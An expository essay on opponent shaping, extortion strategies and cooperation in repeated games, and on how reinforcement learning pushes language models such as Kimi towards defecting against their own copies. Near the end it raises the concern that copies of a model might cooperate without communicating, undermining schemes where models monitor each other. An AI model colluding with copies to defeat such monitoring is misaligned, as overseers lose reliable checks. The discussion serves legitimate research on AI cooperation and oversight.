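### Treating a whole run of learning as one episode

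That figure comes from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which introduces M-FOS, a method that looks further ahead than LOLA. In M-FOS, each of the shaper's moves is the choice of a policy for one full repeated game. The partner updates its policy based on that game, and the shaper sees both policies before choosing its next one. The shaper's score is its total payoff over a run of 100 such updates. Ordinary trial-and-error training improves the shaper from one run to the next, so it doesn't need a formula for how its partner learns.

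Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged −0.51, better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. The learner averaged −2.14, although it could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. The shaper plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between taking an unfair share and defecting outright. Because the learner adjusts in small steps, it is always responding to a policy the shaper no longer uses.

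Later work adapts shaping to larger problems. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies M-FOS, and *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) aims at the partner's beliefs instead of its policy. Another method, advantage alignment, avoids simulating the partner's learning at all. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average prospects in that situation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula, which for two agents replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ with

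A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages) × A₂.

Here β sets the strength of shaping and γ is the discount factor. Suppose βγ is 0.5, and an act has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the act scores −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, and training makes it more common. If they add up to −2, the act scores −3 and becomes rarer. The agent learns to help its partner when its own past results have been good, but not when they have been bad.

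The formula fits into a standard training method and works with more than two agents. Duque and colleagues applied it to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, where it led to higher total wealth than the other methods tested. They first had to make spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective, because the original simulation showed little conflict between private and common interests. The result is good evidence that shaping can scale, though weak evidence about climate policy.

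### A worked extortion strategy

The unfair share that M-FOS takes from its partners has a precise form in game theory. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy imposes

extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (partner's payoff − P),

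where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is a number above 1. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as its partner does.

With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for cheating and 0 for being cheated, one such strategy cooperates with a probability of

- 11/13 after both players cooperated;
- 1/2 after only the extortioner cooperated;
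- 7/26 after only the partner cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

If the partner always cooperates, the share x of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates satisfies x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), so x = 7/11. The extortioner earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73, and its partner earns 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| How often the partner cooperates | How often the extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
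|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An extortioner's partner earns more the more it cooperates. In Press and Dyson's simulations, every partner that only tried to raise its own payoff ended up cooperating fully, though they did not prove that all such learners would. Remembering more of the past doesn't help the partner. Its only alternative is to refuse to cooperate, which lowers both payoffs and helps the partner only if the extortioner changes its strategy and settles for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game.

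Lu and colleagues' shaper found a close approximation of extortion by itself, against a learner that had access to the shaper's next policy and could calculate the best reply. The shaper could therefore no longer exploit its partner's slowness to adapt, but it still averaged −0.71.

### Extortioners in an evolving population

Extortion does badly against itself. If each of two players must gain three times as much as the other, both must gain nothing, so they earn 1 each. As an extortion strategy spreads, it meets itself more often and loses its advantage.

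In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found that extortioners can help cooperation evolve. Extortioners earn the same as unconditional defectors when the two meet, so they can drift into a population of defectors. Once defectors are rare, win-stay, lose-shift can take over. This strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and it does better than extortioners unless the population is very small. In simulations with all strategies that depend only on the previous round, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer.

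Extortion can last when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, because extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that the population that evolves more slowly becomes the extortioner. In one example, the slower-evolving hosts got more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. If the hosts evolved as fast as the microbes, they would start defecting against the microbes they had led to cooperate, and neither side could extort the other.

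Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, also found that extortion strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones, unless extortioners can recognise each other and extort only outsiders. Mimics could exploit this recognition, as they can other kinds.

People do not always respond as a payoff-maximising learner would. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which extortionate programs earned more than each of their human partners but less than generous programs did, because people refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate ones. In a reanalysis by McAvoy and colleagues, people's cooperation with the strongly generous program rose from about 31% in the first three rounds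 to 85% in the last three, while cooperation with the strongly extortionate program ended at 33%. Participants would have earned more money by cooperating more in both cases. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity in longer games where people knew they were playing a computer. The two results are consistent if people refuse unfair treatment mainly when they think another person is responsible for it.

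### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

Two fixed extortioners hold each other at the payoff for mutual defection, but two extortioners that can still learn may do better. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed a three-step explanation in 2025:

1. The best way to treat a naive learner is to extort it, so agents that meet naive learners learn extortion.
2. When two extortioners meet, each one's attempt to shape the other makes the other more cooperative.
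3. A mixed population is therefore necessary, because naive learners make extortion worthwhile and other shapers turn it into cooperation.

The second step follows from the earlier condition on responsiveness. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. An extortioner with χ at 3 can then return cooperation five times out of seven and never cooperate after a defection. Its responsiveness is 5/7, so a partner that cooperates gives up 1 and gets back 10/7, or about 1.43, on average. Two such extortioners therefore both gain by cooperating more often than their strategies prescribe, and cooperation can grow if both keep learning.

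Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether this can happen without separate naive learners and shapers. They trained small neural networks that could use the whole history of a 100-round game. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating. A network was not told whom it was facing and had to infer this from its partner's moves.

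Weis and colleagues used two training methods and ten random seeds, and both methods led to cooperation between the learning networks. Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when they removed the random strategies, and also when they kept them but identified each partner at the start of the game. In their explanation, the random strategies force a network to adapt to its partner during a game, so it behaves like a naive learner that others can extort. Training between games, meanwhile, makes it a shaper. A network that is told its partner's identity does not need to adapt during the game, so others cannot extort it in this way.

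They also tested the steps separately.

- A network trained only against random strategies learned to identify its partner and find a good reply within a single game.
- They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it.
- They then trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

This strongly supports the three-step account in this game, because Weis and colleagues produced each step and also prevented cooperation by removing what it depended on. Two details slightly weaken this evidence. With one training method, removing the random strategies also changed the data the networks first practised on. With the other, some pairs of extortioners went back to defecting after they had started to cooperate.

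Weis and colleagues kept random strategies in half of all games however little they earned. If survival depended on payoffs, most of these strategies would soon disappear, and the networks would no longer need to adapt during a game. The networks might still cooperate, but they could lose the ability to adapt through drift, much as unconditional cooperators spread by drift in a population of conditional ones.

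### Shaping between language model agents

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained the small language model Gemma 2 2B as naive learners and as shapers. A naive learner updated its parameters after every 20-round game. A shaper played five such games in a row, with a running count of past outcomes in its prompt, and updated only after the fifth. It therefore learned from the effect of its moves on the other model's training. The table gives average payoffs per round.

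| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting almost all the time while its partner kept cooperating. Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense could not exploit a partner this far, since an extortioner's partner always does at least as well as under mutual defection. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. Giving a naive learner a summary of past moves did not have the same effect, so the advantage came from training across the partner's updates.

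The same method helped both players in the stag hunt, where nine in ten naive pairs got stuck hunting hares. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper preferred mutual cooperation to cheating. Its naive partner, whose rewards were unchanged, then learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 instead of 1. The effect of shaping on the partner therefore depends on the shaper's goals.

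These experiments used one small model that answered with a single letter each round and could not talk to its partner. They also relied on the partner updating its parameters between games. A deployed model that is no longer trained cannot be shaped this way, although it may still adapt within a conversation, as Weis and colleagues' networks did within a game.

### Which mixture of learners is stable

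Lu and colleagues' results can serve as payoffs in a population of learners. Each entry is the row learner's payoff per round in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Learner | Against naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

Naive learners earn the least against every type of partner, so no mixture that contains them is stable. In a population of only naive learners and LOLA agents, LOLA takes over from any starting share. M-FOS takes over from both by exploiting them, but M-FOS agents cooperate with each other, so the average payoff then rises to −1.01, close to the payoff for full cooperation.

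This good outcome depends on how the shapers learned to play each other. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for each type of partner, so using the table means assuming that a shaper can tell which type it is facing. For games between two shapers, they began training against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other shapers. Only one of their two training methods gave M-FOS a large advantage over LOLA. With the other, M-FOS and LOLA earned almost the same in every game against each other or their own kind, so a small difference in how much computation they need could determine which one spread.

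Fixed extortioners and naive learners settle into a stable mixture instead. Suppose naive learners earn 1 against each other, and extortioners use the worked strategy with χ = 3. If e is the share of extortioners, they average 3.73(1 − e) + e, while naive learners average 1.91e + (1 − e). These are equal when e is 75%, and everyone then earns about 1.68. If χ is 5, extortioners settle at 83% and the average payoff falls to 1.49. A shaper that extorts naive learners but cooperates with its own kind could invade either mixture if it can recognise its own kind.

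The outcome also depends on how long agents can learn before selection compares them. McAvoy and colleagues matched selfish learners with fair-minded learners, which try to raise the pair's total payoff when the two earn similar amounts and to reduce the difference when they do not. Fair-minded learners risk some cooperation at first, then respond in ways that make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish partner. When cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, selfish learning took over if selection acted after fewer than about 20 learning steps. If selection acted after about 60 steps or more, the fair-minded rule took over from any starting share. In between, the rule that was more common at the start determined the outcome. In some other games, selfish learners could survive even with long learning periods, mainly where they already reached efficient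 outcomes by themselves.

### Why shaping is no guide to one-shot games with copies

Cooperation between shapers resembles cooperation between copies, since in both cases an agent takes account of a link between its own behaviour and its partner's. For a shaper, however, the link is causal, because its move changes what the partner experiences and therefore what the partner does later. CDT agents that know their partner is learning have as much reason to shape it as EDT or FDT agents do, so the success of shapers does not favour any of the three decision theories.

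When the game isn't repeated, LOLA's rule can push an agent towards defection more strongly than naive learning does. Let x and y be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate in a single round, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 as in the worked extortion strategy. Agent 2's expected payoff is 1 + 4x − y − xy, so its gain from cooperating more is −1 − x. This is always negative, and more so as agent 1 cooperates more, so agent 1 would make its partner learn to defect faster by cooperating. LOLA's shaping term for agent 1 is therefore −η(4 − x), which adds to the naive term's push towards defection. If cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, the shaping term is zero, and a LOLA agent learns exactly as a naive one does.

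EDT and FDT agents would cooperate with their own copies in the same round, but even two identical LOLA agents would learn to defect.

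## Language models since 2021: training as selection between procedures

Two copies of one language model can face the same dilemma as the two copies of a program described at the start. Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether this teaches copies to cooperate depends on what the training method compares.

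### Comparing responses and comparing policies

Suppose cooperating lowers a copy's score by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. The copies share the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, but each response also involves some randomness, so a model might cooperate in 90% of its responses and defect in the rest.

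One common training method samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each against the others, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this example, where 90% of responses cooperate, a cooperating response averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and a defecting response averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training therefore makes defection more common, and because the gap stays at about 1 whatever the share of cooperation, the model ends up always defecting. Its average score falls from 0.9 to 0, even though training reinforced the higher-scoring response at every step.

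Suppose that training compares whole policies by making several slightly altered versions of the model and having each version play copies of itself. A version that cooperates with probability p gives up p on average and receives 2p, so it scores p. Versions that cooperate more score higher, so selection leads to full cooperation.

Hamilton's rule explains both results. Here b is 2 and c is 1, so cooperation spreads when r exceeds one half. Versions that play only their own copies have an r of 1. Responses sampled from a single model have an r of about zero, because a cooperating response meets nearly the same mixture of partners as a defecting one. In a group of 16, r is −1/15 because no response plays itself.

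Developers can also give each copy the pair's total score as its reward. Cooperating then adds 1 to the reward whatever the partner does, so training favours it even when it compares responses from a single model. The resulting cooperation wouldn't show that the model reasons evidentially, because a CDT agent that cared about the total would cooperate too.

### Reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like problems

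Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. In one of their examples, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so the data may show that careful driving is better. But if the company makes all its cars careful and other drivers find out, they may cut the cars off more often. The daily experiment doesn't measure this effect because it changes the action without changing the policy that other drivers know about.

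In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box. The other box always contains 5. The agent averages 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take only the opaque box. But at any fixed p, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one.

Bell and colleagues analysed learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable in roughly Jeffrey's sense, meaning that every action it might take has the highest expected value given that the learner follows that policy. In their Newcomb problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In a game between two copies of a learner, a policy is ratifiable if it is a best reply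 to itself, so only defection is ratifiable in the prisoner's dilemma.

This result requires the learner to keep exploring. A learner that stops trying both boxes might settle on one box because it hasn't discovered the extra 5. The result also depends on the kind of predictor. If she foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way she fails to predict, then one-boxing responses earn more than two-boxing ones, and an ordinary reinforcement learner can learn to take one box.

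Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy when fleeing carries no penalty is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always takes its highest-rated action, apart from occasional experiments, cannot follow this policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss counts as −10, such a learner switched between moves in longer and longer cycles. Learners that choose higher-rated actions more often, but not always, can settle on a mixture of actions in some problems if they reduce their randomness slowly enough. However, Bell and colleagues constructed a problem in which these learners almost surely never settle.

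Earlier researchers found that learners that assign values to whole policies converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those considered. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that also does more than learn the values of actions. It plans for the worst case when rewards may depend on its policy.

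Language-model training usually adjusts a model's probabilities directly. Bell and colleagues left such methods to later work, but the group calculation above suggests that these methods have an effect in the same direction.

### Language models' answers about decision theory

In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing would get 40% of the first kind right. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

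The 2024 work found that models with a better understanding of decision theory tended to agree more with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. Their agreement with EDT also rose when they used more computation to answer.

This is surprising if reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT. One of the benchmark's developers suggests that AI companies have not yet done much of the kind of multi-agent training that would have this effect. Models may also favour answers that match the user's likely views, and people who ask about unusual decision theories often support those theories.

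The attitude questions also don't measure agreement with FDT separately. When researchers asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to name the correct decision theory, each chose FDT in all 100 samples. A model that agrees with EDT on DTBench may therefore favour another theory that recommends taking one box, such as FDT.

### Training Kimi to defect against itself

Those 100-sample tests come from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026), a study of whether rewarding defection also changes a model's opinions about decision theory. The experiment trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts. Each described a single choice that Kimi and another instance with the same weights and prompt would make separately. In one, two market stalls could hold their prices or cut them. In another, each instance had to name a colour, and a warm colour counted as cooperation.

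The payoffs were those in the example above, except that some prompts gave 10 instead of 2 for cheating. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognised the dilemma. At each training step, Kimi gave 16 responses to each prompt, and each response's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Training levelled off after 70 steps.

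In the market-stall prompt, Kimi at first held its price because it reasoned that the other instance would make the same decision. By the last step, it argued that slashing its price was better whatever the other stall did, and it expected both stalls to slash because the two instances were similar.

The researchers then sampled 1,000 answers from Kimi about which decision theory was correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. Among the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas with copies. Others involved predictors, stag hunts or abstract questions.

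The researchers also checked whether Kimi had become hostile to LessWrong, an internet forum where one-boxing is popular.

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers CDT after reading that LessWrong users favour one-boxing | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |
| Cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
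| LessWrong users are systematically overconfident | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

Kimi became less likely to call the forum's users overconfident, so general hostility to the forum doesn't explain the shift. A loss of ability doesn't explain it either, because Kimi still answered nearly 90% of the capability questions correctly, at most slightly fewer than before.

The experiment has no run that trained Kimi in the opposite direction, for example by using the same prompts but rewarding the pair's total score. If Kimi moved towards EDT or FDT in such a run, the direction of the reward would clearly be the cause. Without that run, some of the shift could come from repeated practice with payoff tables, which may encourage textbook reasoning about dominant strategies whatever the reward.

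The reward depended only on the final choice in each game, so training did not directly select for Kimi's opinions about Newcomb's problem. Similarly, there is no direct selection on replies to offers that nobody makes in the ultimatum game. Kimi's opinions changed anyway, because the same weights produce both the choices and the opinions. This is good evidence that a model can carry a general way of reasoning over to problems that never affected its reward.

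However, the change fell far short of replacing one decision procedure with another. When asked directly, Kimi nearly always answered that cooperation was irrational, but when the question mentioned LessWrong, it reasoned its way to the answer that cooperation was rational. Both arguments apparently remained available, and the wording of the question influenced which one it used.

An EDT agent might also learn to defect in these games without changing its theory. Suppose it considers every frequency of its own cooperation, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and if it defects, with probability 1/3. Its expected payoff is then 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 from cooperating and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from defecting, so it defects. It would cooperate only if doing so raised the probability that its copy cooperates by more than 1/2. Training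 could have left Kimi's theory unchanged and only lowered its estimate of how similar its copies were, but its stated preference for CDT increased instead.

The researchers suggest a possible defence, in which the model first chooses the policy it would want every instance in its position to follow. With the original payoffs, the model would always cooperate, leaving no defections for training to reinforce. But if the payoff for cheating were 4 instead of 2, a policy that cooperates with probability p would average 3p − 2p², which is highest when p is 75%. The quarter of responses that defected would then average 3, while the cooperating ones would average 0.5, so training would again favour defection.

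### Tournaments among language models

Researchers have also run tournaments that measure language models' payoffs without training the models further or copying the winners. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) pitted models against classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model received the history of the match and chose its next move. The models won more often, and by more points, as the number of rounds grew.

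*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) added selection by changing the number of each type of player from one phase to the next according to its results. The players were models from OpenAI and Google's Gemini family, along with strategies such as tit-for-tat. Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament.

The table shows why this chance matters when the partner plays tit-for-tat and the payoffs are 3, 1, 5 and 0, as before. The last two columns give the average total payoff per match.

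| Chance of ending after each round | Average number of rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 |

When a match is likely to end after the first round, a player that defects gains more in that round than it later loses through retaliation. Defection therefore thrived in the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. The tournament for the more advanced models, where that chance was 25%, reached a stable mixture.

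Gemini models were more likely to retaliate and to exploit partners that cooperated too readily, while OpenAI's were more forgiving. *Collaboration and Conflict* warns that a prompt telling a model that defecting is a great strategy would heavily bias its play.

These tournaments are better evidence about styles of play than about decision theories, because even a CDT agent has a causal reason to cooperate with a partner that remembers the last round.

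### A moral AI that undermines its own demand

Outside tournaments, buyers help determine which systems spread. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who choose an AI agent to play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas for them with random partners. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Both cost nothing, and before the agents act, each person can see which kind their partner chose.

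Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation and want to cooperate if they are confident enough that their partner will. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Preferences spread according to material payoffs, which don't include the extra benefit.

With the same payoffs as in the table above and an extra benefit of 3, conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 and cheating at 5. Without AI, everyone defects if conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, because they can't be confident enough that their partners will cooperate. A moral AI solves this problem because conditional cooperators with unconstrained AIs know it will cooperate, so they cooperate when they see one. However, selfish people can also see that someone is using a moral AI, and they cheat that user.

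The table gives average material payoffs when conditional cooperators are in the minority.

| Conditional cooperators | People using moral AI | Conditional cooperators' payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Conditional cooperators accept the lower material payoff because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake. But selfish people earn more and become more common. Moral AI then attracts fewer users, and its use falls to zero as the share of conditional cooperators approaches one sixth. If that share starts between one sixth and one half, moral AI creates cooperation that would not otherwise occur, but leaves fewer conditional cooperators than there would be without it.

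Ao and Wu also consider imperfect versions of moral AI. If partners recognise it only 80% of the time, people stop using it once conditional cooperators fall to about 21%, so more of them remain than with a perfect version. If it instead lets its user choose freely 10% of the time, people keep using it until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5%, so a slightly unreliable moral AI does more long-term damage in this model than a perfectly reliable one.

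Moral AI fails here because it cooperates even with people who are visibly free to cheat. Mimics aren't the cause, since a selfish person can display moral AI only by accepting its restriction, much as a yeast cell can get the full adhesion of *FLO1* only by making the protein. An AI that cooperated only with others under the same restriction, as FairBot does with programs it can prove will cooperate, would remove most of the cheats' advantage.

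Letting people refuse to deal with each other can have a similar effect. In one equilibrium, everyone uses moral AI and refuses partners who don't, so selfish people and conditional cooperators earn the same. But other equilibria still favour selfish people.

The model also assumes that human preferences evolve more slowly than people choose between AIs. This reasonable assumption makes the prediction less relevant to actual products, because developers could redesign a moral AI long before human preferences changed much. The result is more a warning about unconditional cooperation than a forecast that constrained AI will disappear.

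### Natural selection and deliberate design

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition may favour AI systems with fewer moral constraints. In Ao and Wu's summary, such systems can behave responsibly when that is useful and remain free to take other profitable actions. If customers and developers keep choosing the more profitable systems, constraints could gradually disappear, much as natural selection removes traits that lower fitness.

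Developers, however, choose many of their systems' traits deliberately. Ao and Wu note that OpenAI and Anthropic set some rules that users cannot override, while xAI puts more emphasis on user control. Developers can also test for a decision procedure before anyone buys the system. Anthropic explains that it might want to do this because models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which could make it riskier to use them to monitor each other. A developer that acted on this concern could reject a procedure no matter how much its users earned.

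Organisms mostly inherit traits from their parents, but a developer can adopt a rival's training method without copying the rival's model. A method may spread even if the first system trained with it fails commercially, so its popularity is weak evidence that systems using it earn more. Unwanted side effects can spread too. For example, if several companies compare responses in the same way, they could all push their models towards defecting against copies.

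These are good reasons to reject a close analogy with natural selection, but competitive pressure remains. Developers can deliberately control only the traits they know about, and the Kimi experiment shows that rewarding one kind of choice can change opinions that weren't part of the reward. Developers also need customers. In Willis and colleagues' simulation of consumers, people in large groups mostly ended up with selfish assistants because they copied whoever was earning more. A developer that refuses to sell such assistants may lose business to one that sells them.

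Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make copies of a model work together, because copies that sabotage each other are of little use on a shared task. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one commenter argues that companies therefore need only the kind of agent that a CDT agent would choose to become, which would cooperate with its copies because of commitments made in advance. Another replies that training for such teamwork would probably push models away from CDT, by the same mechanism that pushed Kimi towards it. A buyer who sees only that the copies finish the job has no reason to prefer either kind of agent.
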